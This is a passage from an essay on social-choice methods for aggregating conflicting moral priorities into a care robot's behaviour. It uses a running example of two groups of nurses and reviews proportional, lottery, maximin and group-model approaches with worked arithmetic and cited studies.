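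They also prove that Squared Kemeny is the only rule with this property that meets three milder conditions. Renaming the ranked items must not affect the result (neutrality). If two populations would separately get some of the same orderings, the combined population must get exactly those (reinforcement). And a large enough population must be able to outweigh any other (continuity). An older theorem derives Kemeny's rule from neutrality, reinforcement and a majority condition. A designer who finds the mild conditions reasonable is therefore choosing between the majority condition and proportionality, and the theorems don't establish which is right.

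With more than two orderings in the data, the guarantees are looser. Lederer and colleagues prove that if a share α of people hold an ordering, the result's distance from it is at most √((1 − α)/α) times the greatest possible distance. This factor is one half for a group of 80 per cent and 2 for a group of 20 per cent, so the bound sets no real limit for the smaller group. A second bound limits the average distance to the orderings of any group, even one whose members disagree, but it is uninformative for groups of a quarter or less. The exact worst cases, which they computed for six items, are better than these bounds suggest. The greatest distance falls roughly in line with increases in the group's share, although the rule can still completely reverse an ordering that 17 per cent of people hold (almost half under Kemeny's rule).

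A rule that responds to small groups also responds to noise. Suppose nine people in a hundred ranked the four norms backwards as a joke and the other 91 all held S, T, C, R. Squared Kemeny would produce a tie between orderings one swap away from the majority's, one of which puts truthful answers above preventing injury. Under Kemeny's rule, the nine would not change the result. Squared Kemeny cannot distinguish conviction from error, so the designer has to do that before using it.

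It also rewards some false answers. Suppose 40 of the 80 pretend to rank refusals above confidences, although everybody actually ranks confidences higher. The average squared distance is then 3.6 for S, T, C, R and 3.8 for S, C, T, R, so the majority's true ordering wins. Paid annotators are unlikely to coordinate like this, but a professional body answering a consultation might. Computation is a smaller worry. Finding the best ordering is NP-hard in general, but Lederer and colleagues could solve random cases with up to 80 items reasonably quickly, and four norms have only 24 orderings to check.

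### Which agreements count

Squared Kemeny can leave a group with nothing at all. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, gives an example with five items, which could be norms:

| Share of people | Ordering |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 30% | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |
| 30% | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 |
| 30% | 3, 4, 5, 2, 1 |

The rule returns 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, the reverse of what the 10 per cent want. Only one other group puts norm 1 first, and that group is three times their size and ranks the other four norms in the opposite order. The remaining two groups put norm 1 last, so moving it to the bottom brings the result closer to both. The result wins narrowly, scoring 20.2 against 20.4 if norm 1 moves up one place (lower is better). Lederer proves that such cases exist for any larger number of norms, though the group whose ordering is reversed gets smaller, at about 2 per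 cent with 20 norms.

His fairness condition rules this out. If a share α of the people hold the same ordering of m norms, the single ordering must agree with theirs on at least α · m(m − 1)/2 pairs of norms, rounded down to a whole number. For the 10 per cent above, that means at least one of the ten pairs, but the single ordering agrees with them on none.

The Proportional Sequential Borda rule always meets the condition. It fills the ordering from the top down, with a budget for each group:

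1. Each group starts with a budget equal to its share of the people times the number of pairs.
2. Every unplaced norm gets a score. Each group contributes its remaining budget multiplied by the number of other unplaced norms that it ranks below this one. The norm with the highest score takes the next place.
3. The place costs as many units as there are norms still to come after it. The groups pay in proportion to what they contributed to the winning score, up to the limit of their budgets.
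4. The process repeats with the norms and budgets that remain.

A group that gets its way early thus has less to spend later. For the care robot, with six pairs, the rule runs as follows:

| Place | Budget of the 80 | Budget of the 20 | Scores | Norm placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.80 | 1.20 | S 15.6, T 9.6, C 8.4, R 2.4 | S |
| Second | 2.03 | 0.97 | T 4.06, C 3.97, R 0.97 | T |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.97 | C 1.00, R 0 | C |

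The result is S, T, C, R, the majority's ordering unchanged. With 21 nurses in the minority instead of 20, confidences would take second place. The result still meets the proportional guarantee. The 20 are entitled to agreement on 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 pairs, rounded down to one, and the majority's ordering already agrees with them on the two undisputed pairs. That ordering would meet the guarantee even if the minority made up 49 per cent.

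Lederer gives a similar example in which six equal groups all rank one item above another. A ranking with those two items at the top satisfies the condition because of that single shared pair. He calls this counterintuitive and proposes a stricter condition based on what groups would pay for each placement. Proportional Sequential Borda also meets that one, so the stricter condition does not help the 20 either.

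The obvious fix is to count only contested pairs, since the 20 complained that they lose whenever there is a dispute. If agreed pairs count, a designer can also satisfy the condition by adding norms that nobody questions. For example, adding "do not set fire to the house" to the top of everyone's ordering gives the 20 four more pairs of agreement without changing how the robot treats any patient.

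Counting only contested pairs seems right for two stable blocs, but "contested" has no clear meaning once there are many groups. One eccentric can make every pair contested, and a group could enlarge its claim by disputing more pairs. Counting only contested pairs also ignores agreement, which has some value, since a nurse who shares most of the robot's priorities has less to object to than one who shares none. A designer with messier data could treat a pair as contested when a bloc of some minimum size disputes it, but would have to decide what that minimum should be.

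How the share is rounded would then matter as much as how the pairs are counted. For example, a fifth of four contested pairs is 0.8, which Squared Kemeny rounds to one pair and Lederer's convention would round down to none.

Both guarantees are also strongest for groups whose members have identical orderings, which real groups seldom do. For groups whose members' orderings differ, Lederer proves that the ordering produced by Proportional Sequential Borda agrees with any share α of the people, on average, on at least α/4 times the total number of pairs, minus 3/16. For the 20 nurses, this is about a ninth of one pair.

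### An ordering nobody holds

None of the hundred nurses ranks the norms in the compromise order S, C, T, R. This order separates confidences from refusals, which the group of 20 keeps together as the patient's own decisions. A robot that follows it will keep a patient's diagnosis from her son because it is her secret, then take her blood pressure against her will because he asked for the reading. A nurse from either group could justify her own ordering in a sentence, but the only ready explanation for the compromise is the arithmetic that produced it.

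Ronald Dworkin raised this kind of objection in *Law's Empire* (1986). Suppose a legislature that is divided over abortion allows it for women born in odd years and forbids it for women born in even years. Each side might prefer this to losing outright, but Dworkin thought nearly everyone would find it wrong, because a government should act on principles it is willing to apply in every case. The robot's compromise is less arbitrary, since the robot treats every request for a diagnosis alike. But the robot still accepts the minority's reason in one kind of case and rejects the same reason in another.

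The choice of which case the minority wins has no moral basis either. The 20 win the dispute between truthfulness and confidences because those two norms are neighbours in the majority's ordering, and no other contested pair can swap places there without moving a third norm. To win the stairs case, the minority needs R above S. Everyone ranks S above T and C above R, so the only ordering that does this is the minority's own, C, R, S, T. A single ordering therefore can't give the minority the stairs case and the majority the rest.

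As a result, a rule meant to protect minorities can overrule a large majority on what may be the most serious of the four questions. If the group sizes were reversed, so that 80 nurses held C, R, S, T, Squared Kemeny would return C, S, R, T. The robot would hold a patient on the stairs who refuses an arm, even though four nurses in five think it should not. Those nurses would have to make up more than 87.5 per cent of the total for the rule to rank R above S.

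Counting pairs also treats them as equally important, even though some conflicts may arise far more often than others, and one may lead to a broken hip and another only to an awkward conversation. If the son asks about the diagnosis once and the patient refuses an arm every morning, the diagnosis pair is a quarter of the contested pairs but a tiny fraction of the contested decisions. A designer could weight each pair by how often it arises and how much is at stake. The designer can get frequencies from records, but the two groups will disagree about the stakes, and no weighting removes the constraint that ties the stairs to the other three pairs.

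Defenders of compromise have a good answer to part of this. Martin Benjamin argued in *Splitting the Difference* (1990) that people can accept a middle position without betraying their convictions, because they also value living and working with others who disagree. On this view, a settlement doesn't have to express any one person's morality. A coalition government's programme rarely does, and voters don't usually think it illegitimate for that reason.

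Someone could also defend S, C, T, R, even though no nurse in the sample holds it. A disclosed secret stays disclosed, whereas a blood pressure cuff is unpleasant for a minute, so a person might rank keeping confidences above answering the family's questions, and respecting refusals below both.

The weakness in the answer is that Benjamin's compromises are made by people, whereas a program found S, C, T, R by minimising a sum, without any negotiation between the nurses. A designer could make the computed ordering more like a negotiated compromise by showing it to both groups, with its consequences in actual cases, and asking whether they could work with it and why. If neither group can give a reason for how the ordering splits the cases, it is a poor basis for deciding how to treat a patient, however proportional it is.

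### Shares across many decisions

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that when two groups want opposite rankings of a single pair, any rule that doesn't use chance leaves one of them with nothing. For example, the robot either holds the patient on the stairs or does not, so one group gets its way and the other doesn't. A proportional share then has to come from many decisions taken together.

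Their own solution keeps one fixed priority structure, in the form of weights. Instead of the ordinary average of people's weight vectors, they use the angular mean, the vector θ that minimises

Σ αᵢ · angle(θ, θᵢ)²,

where αᵢ is the share of people with the vector θᵢ. With two groups, this vector turns away from the majority's by exactly the minority's share of the angle between them. If the differences between options point in all directions equally often, a minority of 20 per cent therefore wins 20 per cent of the disputes at any angle. Under the ordinary average, its share shrank as the angle grew. For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that a group with share α agrees with the result on at least a share α of all choices.

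For norms, that general guarantee is very weak. People who all regard every violation as bad have weight vectors at most 90 degrees apart, so under the same assumption the majority's weights already agree with any minority on at least half of all choices. The angular mean does better than its guarantee, but not always on the choices that matter. With the care robot's weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, it yields about S = 6.52, T = 3.26, C = 3.24 and R = 1.62. Truthfulness still slightly outweighs confidences, and the 20 lose all four conflicts between single norms.

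The experimental scores also need careful interpretation. Baharav and colleagues tested five rules on three sets of moral preferences and scored each rule by dividing the worst-served person's agreement with the result by her proportional entitlement. In a set of 404 people judging kidney allocation, every rule scored over 130. But each person's entitlement was only a quarter of one per cent, so a score of 135 means that the worst-served person agreed with the result on about a third of comparisons, fewer than a coin toss would give her. When the team kept only the two features that divided people most, the ordinary average scored 0.3 (agreement on about 0.1 per cent of comparisons), the angular mean 3.3 (about 0.8 per cent) and Proportional Sequential Borda 76 (about 19 per cent). The angular mean therefore gave everyone at least their entitlement, even though it agreed with the worst-served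 person on less than one in a hundred comparisons.

Proportional Sequential Borda can do so much better because it draws up a new ranking for each batch of options. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* goes further by studying three rules that let groups take turns. One requires everybody's views on all future decisions, and another requires the number of decisions to come. Only the third, Sequential Phragmén, is suitable for a robot that cannot foresee its conflicts. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the rule divides among the people who support the chosen option. The rule picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load among its supporters as low as possible, so people who have often had their way find it harder to win again.

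Suppose the robot meets a series of contested conflicts. The first three victories for the 80 raise each member's load to 1/80, 2/80 and then 3/80. A victory for the 20 would give each of them a load of 1/20, or 4/80. The fourth conflict is therefore a tie, and if the 80 win it, the 20 win the fifth. The pattern then repeats, so the minority wins one conflict in five. The designer does not have to identify the groups in advance, because the guarantee covers any set of people who keep supporting the same options. In the paper's Moral Machine test, the proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally across countries than the single model trained on everyone's answers.

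Turn-taking can also let the minority decide the stairs case without letting it decide everything else, which no fixed ordering can do. The drawback is that the robot treats identical cases differently. It would hold the patient on Monday and let her go on Friday because it was the 20's turn to decide, and if a trivial conflict came fifth, they would use their turn on that. The paper concedes that its model may fit imperfectly where decisions are connected. Hiring committees, another of its applications, can alternate between specialisms without wronging any applicant in quite this way.

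### Deciding by lot

The simplest proportional method is random dictatorship, which draws one demonstrator at random and follows her ordering. The 20 then have a 20 per cent chance of prevailing on each contested pair, including the stairs. The robot always acts on an ordering that somebody holds and can explain, so it avoids the incoherence of the computed compromise. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's answers matter only if she is drawn. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only rule that treats voters alike, gives nobody anything to gain by lying, and never selects an option that everybody ranks below another.

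If three of the hundred demonstrators are pranksters, a random draw gives a 3 per cent chance that the robot obeys one of them. The draw could also pick someone who discounts harm to outsiders, so the designer has to screen the orderings first and use their own judgement about which to exclude. Families also cannot know what the robot will do until it has drawn a name.

Repeated draws also distort the shares when a violation cannot be undone. Suppose only 20 nurses in a hundred would tell the son his mother's diagnosis, and the robot draws afresh each time he asks. The chance that it has still not told him after ten requests is 0.8¹⁰, about 11 per cent. A norm that must always hold is permanently broken the first time a draw goes against it, so the side that favours an irreversible act nearly always wins in the end. Turn-taking has the same problem. Drawing once for each patient and keeping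 the result would solve it, and would let the family know what to expect. The proportions would then hold across patients, while each patient would have a single ordering.

People do accept lotteries that put others at risk of injury or death, such as the American draft lottery of 1969, which decided by birth date who would be called up first. John Broome's essay *Fairness* (1990) explains the appeal of a lottery, which is that it at least gives each person a chance when several have equal claims to something they cannot share. But the draft lottery distributed a burden among people who had equal claims to avoid it, and did not decide whether the war was right. On the stairs, the draw would choose between moral views, and the patient, who has no reason to care which nurse's turn it was, would be the one who falls or gets held.

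However, patients already live with something like this lottery. If shifts are assigned without regard to nurses' views, a patient meets one of the 20 on about one shift in five, and few people object. A lottery would preserve this variety, which a robot that always followed the majority would remove. The comparison is only partly fair, because a nurse on the stairs, unlike a lottery, can change her mind after seeing how steady the patient is and is accountable for what happens.

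A lottery therefore seems acceptable for the blood pressure reading, where either outcome is minor and brief, but it is much harder to justify on the stairs. If the robot lets go and the patient breaks her hip, her family will ask why, and telling them that we drew one of the 20 at random would be a worse answer than either group of nurses could give.

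## Objectives that favour the worst-served group

A proportional rule gives each group influence in line with its size, so a very small group may get nothing. Maximin chooses the option under which the worst-served person or group does best, regardless of group size.

John Rawls made the idea famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that people who had to choose the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it would want the worst-off position to be as good as possible. John Harsanyi replied that they would want the highest average, since each of them was equally likely to turn out to be anyone. The care robot raises the same dispute. A nurse who doesn't know which group she belongs to, but knows that 80 in 100 rank the norms S, T, C, R, minimises her expected swap distance by choosing that ordering. If she refuses to gamble on being in the majority, she will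 look for the ordering she could best live with in either group. (Rawls was concerned with people who have the least income and opportunity, which is different from having one's opinions followed least.)

### The smallest greatest distance

With strict rankings, maximin picks the ordering whose greatest swap distance from anybody is smallest. The 80 and the 20 are four swaps apart, so the greatest distance cannot be less than 2. Two orderings achieve that:

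| Ordering | Conflicts the 20 win | Conflicts the 80 win |
|---|---|---|
| S, C, R, T | The diagnosis, the blood pressure | The hoarded pills, the stairs |
| C, S, T, R | The hoarded pills, the diagnosis | The stairs, the blood pressure |

Every nurse is exactly two swaps from both C, S, T, R and S, C, R, T, so maximin rates the two orderings equally. They differ greatly for a patient who is hoarding pills, because C, S, T, R puts keeping her confidences above preventing injury and S, C, R, T does the reverse. S, C, R, T seems easier to defend because it puts safety first, then what the patient has decided for herself, then what her family wants to know. A robot with the other ordering would keep quiet about pills that could kill her, but would hold her on the stairs against her will. This argument for S, C, R, T rests on a moral judgment about the norms, which can't be derived from swap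 counts.

If two options are equally good for the worst-served person, a refinement called leximin compares them for the second-worst served, then the third, and so on. It doesn't break the tie here, because all hundred nurses are at distance 2 either way. If another nurse joined who held S, C, R, T, she alone would break the tie, because leximin would choose her ordering, which puts her at distance 0 instead of 2.

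Maximin can also compare groups by their members' average distance. The result then depends on how the designer draws the groups. If the designer groups the nurses by ordering, the result doesn't change. If the designer groups them by ward, and each ward has four majority nurses for every minority nurse, the majority's ordering gives every ward its lowest average distance, 0.8. Maximin over wards then returns the same ordering as Kemeny's rule. Grouping by shift may not help the 20 minority nurses either. If they all work nights alongside 20 majority nurses, moving any contested pair their way brings the ordering closer to half the night shift and takes it further from the other half. The night shift's average stays at 2, so leximin chooses the day shift's favourite, S, T, C, R. The 20 gain only if they make up more than half of some group.

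### One record can move everyone

Because maximin ignores how many people hold each ordering, it would still choose the two compromise orderings if the minority were a single nurse. Someone who thinks that moral objections shouldn't be summed across people may accept this, but it is harder to accept when the single nurse made a mistake. Suppose 99 nurses hold S, T, C, R and one misreads the instructions and submits the exact reverse. The two orderings are six swaps apart, so maximin favours the orderings that are three swaps from each. There are six of these, including T, C, R, S, which puts preventing injury last.

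Collecting more data makes this worse. In the noise model fitted earlier, the chance that error alone produces at least one ordering four or more swaps from the centre rises from about 65 per cent with a hundred nurses to above 99.99 per cent with a thousand. Errors tend to cancel in an average as the data grow, but the largest error tends to get larger. This seems a decisive objection to applying maximin to individual records in a large dataset.

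Nurses can also benefit their group by exaggerating. In the original example, suppose one of the 20 reports R, C, T, S, the reverse of the majority's ordering, instead of her true ordering, C, R, S, T. Leximin now returns C, S, R, T, which is three swaps from both the majority's ordering and her false report but only one from her true ordering. She has won her group three of the four contested pairs. A majority nurse could do the same by reporting T, S, R, C, which would move the result to S, C, T, R if everyone else reported truthfully.

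Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, prove that such problems are unavoidable. They study groups that answer logically connected yes-or-no questions. A norm ordering fits this description, since it answers six questions of the form "does S outrank T?" and the answers have to form a ranking. They define two egalitarian axioms:

- Maximin: no other result would bring everyone closer than the worst-served person is now.
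- Equity: no other result would make the largest gap between two people's distances smaller.

No rule that satisfies either axiom can always stop people from gaining by lying. The maximin rule that returns all tied results resists two cruder tactics, abstaining and reporting the exact opposite of one's view. Rules that satisfy the equity axiom are vulnerable to both tactics.

The two axioms can also conflict. Botan and colleagues construct a case in which one result leaves two people at distances 1 and 3, and another leaves both at distance 4. Maximin selects the first and equity the second, although the second is worse for both people. For the care robot, the ordering T, C, R, S is three swaps from every nurse. Equity rates it as highly as the two maximin orderings because the gap between nurses is zero in all three, even though it serves every nurse worse and both groups rank safety above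 truthful answers. Equity makes more sense when envy is the problem. Botan and colleagues give the example of a kindergarten teacher, who may do best to choose toys that none of the children like much.

Both rules are computationally hard in general, even when the questions have no logical connections. This doesn't matter with four norms, which have only 24 orderings, but the 19 driving objectives in the ScenicRules benchmark have about 120 quadrillion. For problems of this kind, Botan and colleagues propose answer set programming, in which the designer states the constraints and a general-purpose solver searches for the best result.

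### From the median to the midpoint

When priorities are numbers, there are intermediate options between following the majority and following maximin. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, choose the consensus value x that minimises

Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x|^p,

where xᵢ is what person i reports and wᵢ is that person's influence. The method is called ℓp-regression. They call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. With a single number, p = 1 gives the median, p = 2 the mean and p = ∞ the midpoint between the two most extreme reports, where the influence weights disappear.

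Suppose that each nurse divides a total weight of 1 between respecting refusals and preventing injury. Eighty give refusals 0.2 and twenty give them 0.8. For p above 1, the consensus divides the distance between the groups in the ratio (20/80)^(1/(p−1)) to 1. To see what this does on the stairs, suppose the robot steadies a refusing patient only if the weight on injury, multiplied by the chance that she falls, exceeds the weight on refusals:

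| p | Consensus weight on refusals | The robot steadies her if the chance of a fall exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 67% |
| ∞ | 0.50 | 100%, so never |

If every patient who refused an arm were certain to fall, the first three weights would lead to the same action, so the minority would gain nothing from a shift between them. They would also gain nothing if the risk were always about 10 per cent, because the robot would let the patient go whatever the value of p. The shift affects the action only when the risk lies between the thresholds. At 40 per cent, for example, moving from p = 1 to p = 2 reverses the decision.

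The last row of the table also shows that the midpoint between two sets of weights can produce behaviour that is far from the middle. A weight of 0.5 is halfway between the groups' weights, but a robot that uses it never holds a refusing patient, which is exactly what the 20 want.

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to data from 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They used the share of people in each country who called religion important as that country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness. With countries weighted by population, the consensus preference for religiosity was 0.444 at p = 1 and 0.580 at p = ∞. The second figure is the midpoint between Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22), and population weights do not change it.

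They also aggregated judgments of adoption by same-sex couples, on a scale from −1 to 1. The utilitarian consensus was mildly favourable, at 0.007 for religious respondents and 0.187 for the others. The egalitarian consensus was unfavourable, at −0.158 and −0.077. An objective meant to protect minorities therefore turned against same-sex couples, because the countries that disapprove of them were the ones furthest from the consensus. The worst-served respondent is not always the person with the most to lose. (Lera-Leri and colleagues present the study only as an illustration of the method.)

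The egalitarian figures are also less definite than they look. At p = ∞ the formula depends only on the largest gap between any country and the consensus on any question. Here that gap is set by Azerbaijan (−0.85) and Iceland (0.70), which disagree most over adoption, among less religious respondents. Any consensus must be at least 0.775 away from one of them, so every other number can vary freely as long as no gap exceeds 0.775. For religious respondents' view of divorce, the published consensus is 0.029, but anything from about −0.22 to 0.28 would do equally well. Leximin would remove this slack by then minimising the next-largest gap. Minimising the largest single gap also neglects a country that disagrees moderately about everything, even though that country may be the worst served overall.

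A follow-up paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), shows the pull of outliers using 25 invented people, most of them clustered together. As p rises, the consensus moves from the centre of the cluster towards the few people who are far away. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) compares the two extremes of p using the views of 876 people on energy policy in a Dutch municipality. For views on which values were relevant to which policies, the egalitarian consensus kept everyone's score between −12.33 and −8, where 0 is a perfect match. This range was narrow, but most people scored worse than when the researchers allowed several agreements instead of one.

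### Whose scale decides who is worst served

Maximin has to compare how badly different people are served. Swap distances make this look easy by assuming that a swap matters equally to everyone. With numerical scores the difficulty is plain. Suppose two nurses score three ways of dealing with the patient on the stairs:

| | Hold her | Call a nurse and wait | Let her go |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse | 10 | 6 | 2 |
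| Second nurse | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Second nurse, same view on a smaller scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Using maximin on the first two rows, the robot calls a nurse, because the lower score for that option is 5. If the second nurse divides all her scores by ten, the highest of the lowest scores becomes her 1 for letting the patient go. The robot now does what she likes best, even though her preferences haven't changed, because a person who uses small numbers always looks badly served.

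We can't tell from her behaviour which scale is right, since she would make the same choices with either. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) therefore replace scores with ranks, which don't change when someone's scores are stretched. A policy is a complete plan for what the machine does in each situation, and they represent each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. All the possible policies form a solid shape in many dimensions, and a person's rank for one policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies she likes no better than that one. A policy is q-quantile fair if everyone gives it a rank of at least q.

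They prove that some policy always gives everyone a q of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, however many people there are and however much they disagree. Any flat cut through the shape's centre of gravity leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so each person ranks the policy at that point at least as high as 1/e of the alternatives. This is a modest guarantee, since a person may still prefer nearly two-thirds of the alternatives. Their algorithm therefore searches for the highest q that a policy can give everyone. For the care robot, ranks and swap distances agree, and each nurse prefers either maximin ordering to 15 of the 24 possible ones.

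Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Each of the people it serves cares about certain warehouses, and the sizes of their penalties for incidents differ widely. The Gini index measures inequality between their results, with 0 for complete equality:

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
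|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Leximin on raw scores | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Highest shared quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With ten people, leximin on raw scores produced results no more equal than maximising the total did. This is good evidence that an egalitarian objective can fail when people use different scales, but weaker evidence for using quantiles, because the experiment built in the different scales and then measured inequality after removing them. A fairer comparison would have used leximin on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each person. Quantiles also depend on which policies count as possible. If the designer adds many absurd policies that everybody dislikes, the chosen policy rises in everyone's ranking even though nobody is better served.

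The same problem affects language models. They are usually trained on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits one scoring function, or reward model, to everybody's choices between pairs of answers. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues sorted annotators into groups with expectation–maximisation, fitted a reward model to each group, and trained the language model to raise the lowest group's expected reward. They reported that the win rate for minority groups improved by over 33 per cent without a loss for the majority. This was an early demonstration on small models, and the preferences were fairly easy to reconcile. In one test, the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones. A review can be both, whereas in the stairs example no action satisfies both groups.

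Reward models fitted to pairwise comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but it can change which group looks worst served. A designer therefore has to set a common starting point, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the untrained model, and that choice affects which group gets priority. There is also less data on small groups, so their reward models are the least reliable, and maximin may train the machine hardest on those scores.

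### What people endorse

Moral arguments for maximin would persuade the public more if people found its results fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared two other objectives. The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's benefits. The Nash product multiplies them, after raising each group's benefit to the power of its share of the population, so a very low benefit for any group lowers the product. Both belong to a family of objectives with one parameter for aversion to inequality, which is 0 for the sum, 1 for the Nash product and infinity for maximin.

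Moore and colleagues told American adults that a health department was considering three proposals affecting three equally large groups, and asked which was the best compromise. Suppose one proposal saves two groups $101 per medical visit and the third group $1, while another saves each group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201), which the Nash objective maximises. When the two objectives disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the Nash option in 116 of 216 answers (54 per cent) and the option with the largest sum in 37 (17 per cent). Charts raised the Nash share to between 67 and 76 per cent.

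The result without charts may partly reflect confusion. When both objectives favoured the same proposal, people shown no charts picked it only 42 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The charts made the task clearer and strengthened the preference for the Nash option, even when the chart was designed to display the sum.

These answers are weak evidence on whether people prefer the Nash product to maximin, because every benefit in the main set of scenarios was 1, 51 or 101. With those numbers, a proposal that gives some group only 1 can never have a higher product than one that gives everybody at least 51, so the Nash option is always among maximin's choices. However, Moore and colleagues report a separate comparison in which people strongly preferred the Nash option. They also cite earlier experiments, by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues, in which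 participants preferred a larger total to maximin.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant in a harvesting game where some players had better positions than others. The assistant could either raise the group's total or prioritise the worst-off. Participants who chose without knowing their own position were more likely to favour the worst-off, and more likely to stand by their choice once they knew how it would affect them.

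The findings don't strictly conflict, because people can want to help the worst-off without giving them absolute priority, as maximin does. But all these experiments concerned material benefits. Someone who wants the longest waiting times cut first may still think a vote should settle whether a robot can hold a patient against her will. The studies therefore give some support to avoiding very bad results for any group, but almost none to any particular way of combining norm orderings.

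Like maximin, the Nash product needs a starting point from which to measure benefits. Adding a constant to one group's benefits can change which option wins, although multiplying them by ten doesn't. Let d be the number of contested pairs that the robot resolves in favour of the 20. If only contested pairs count as benefits, the product is (4 − d)^0.8 × d^0.2. It is highest at d = 1, which yields S, C, T, R, the same ordering as the Squared Kemeny rule. If the two agreed pairs also count, the product becomes (6 − d)^0.8 × (2 + d)^0.2, and the majority's ordering wins.

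### Size floors, filters and softer objectives

The obvious repair for maximin is a size floor, under which a bloc counts only if it contains, say, 5 per cent of the demonstrators. Another is to extend the Squared Kemeny rule by raising swap distances to higher powers, which brings the result closer to maximin. A useful objective should give the 20 nurses something without letting one reversed record move the other 99:

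| Objective | Contested pairs the 20 win against the 80 | Swaps that one reversed record causes against 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (Kemeny) | 0 | 0 |
| Distance squared | 1 | 0 |
| Distance cubed | 1 | 0 |
| Distance to the fourth power | 2 | 1 |
| Maximin over people | 2 | 3 |
| Maximin over blocs of at least 5% | 2 | 0 |

The size floor does best on these two tests, but losing one member can cost a bloc all the protection the floor gives it. Five nurses in a hundred would win two of their four contested pairs, the same number that 49 nurses would win, but four nurses would win none. A small bloc would therefore have a strong reason to recruit one more member, and the majority would have a strong reason to dispute who belongs to it. The floor also works only if the designer has already found the blocs, and small ones are the hardest to distinguish from noise.

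Asking the same people again before fitting filters out noise, such as the answers of the nurse who misread the instructions. It doesn't stop someone who exaggerates consistently or remove sincere orderings that deserve no protection, such as that of a demonstrator who wants the robot to neglect outsiders. Under Kemeny's rule the others would outvote such a person, but maximin over people gives that one ordering as much influence as all the others combined.

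With a weighted blend of the average distance and the greatest distance, the result for the care robot changes abruptly. If the greatest distance has less than 37.5 per cent of the weight, the 20 win no pairs. Above that they win two, and no weighting gives them exactly one.

Squared or cubed distances are safer when the data may contain bad records, but they produce the ordering S, C, T, R, which separates the patient's confidences from her refusals. The ordering S, C, R, T keeps the two together and still puts her safety first, but to reach it the designer needs an objective close to maximin, data clean enough to trust that objective, and a moral reason for rejecting C, S, T, R.

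## Separate models for groups and rules for which one governs

A robot with only one ordering can favor the 20 nurses on a contested pair only at the expense of the 80. A robot that stores several orderings can steady one patient on the stairs and let another walk alone. To build one, a designer fits a separate priority structure, called a group model, to each group using only that group's data, then adds a deference rule for choosing which model governs a given case. Engineers have worked mostly on fitting the models, but the deference rule determines whether the robot ever uses the minority's model.

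### Learning the groups and their priorities together

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people roughly agree on what values such as safety and comfort mean, but weigh them differently. Their algorithm therefore asks two kinds of question about a pair of courses of events: which one is better for a named value, and which one is better overall. Answers about single values establish the shared meaning, and answers about the whole reveal the weights. The algorithm works as follows:

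1. Neural networks learn from a first batch of answers how well each action serves each value. Everybody shares these scores.
2. The algorithm assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best reproduce her overall preferences. It then adjusts the clusters' weights and the shared scores to fit the new membership, and repeats.
3. It learns by trial and error in a simulation how to act under each cluster's weights.
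4. At intervals, it asks randomly chosen people about courses of events from those trials, then returns to step 2.

Step 4 needs the extra questions because scores that fit the first batch can still be wrong about situations the machine gets into later.

Two measures describe the result. Let d be the share of comparisons on which two sets of preferences disagree. Then

representativeness = 1 − (the average d between each person and her cluster's model),

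conciseness = the smallest d between any two clusters' models.

The aim is to minimize (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), which favors a close fit and discourages clusters that nearly duplicate each other. For the care robot, a single model with the majority's ordering has a representativeness of 0.867. Two models raise representativeness to 1, and their conciseness is 0.667 because the groups disagree on four of the six pairs.

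Representativeness is an average over people, so it can hide a small group's disagreement, just as a single fitted ordering can. If only two nurses in a hundred held the minority ordering, one model for everybody would score 0.987, even though it would agree with those two on only a third of the pairs. A designer should also check the score of the worst-served person.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In one, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort.

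| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
| Different sets of weights among them | 5 | 14 |
| Clusters found, over ten runs | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Representativeness of an earlier version without step 4 | 0.915 | 0.771 |
| Conciseness | 0.049 | 0.044 |

The fitting worked well in these tests, and the extra questions clearly helped. But all the data are synthetic, and the researchers gave every simulated person the same understanding of each value, so the assumption of shared meaning was true by construction. Each set of weights also belonged to the same number of people (three in one test, two in the other). The tests therefore show that the method can separate groups of equal size, but not whether it would detect a group that makes up a fifth of the population.

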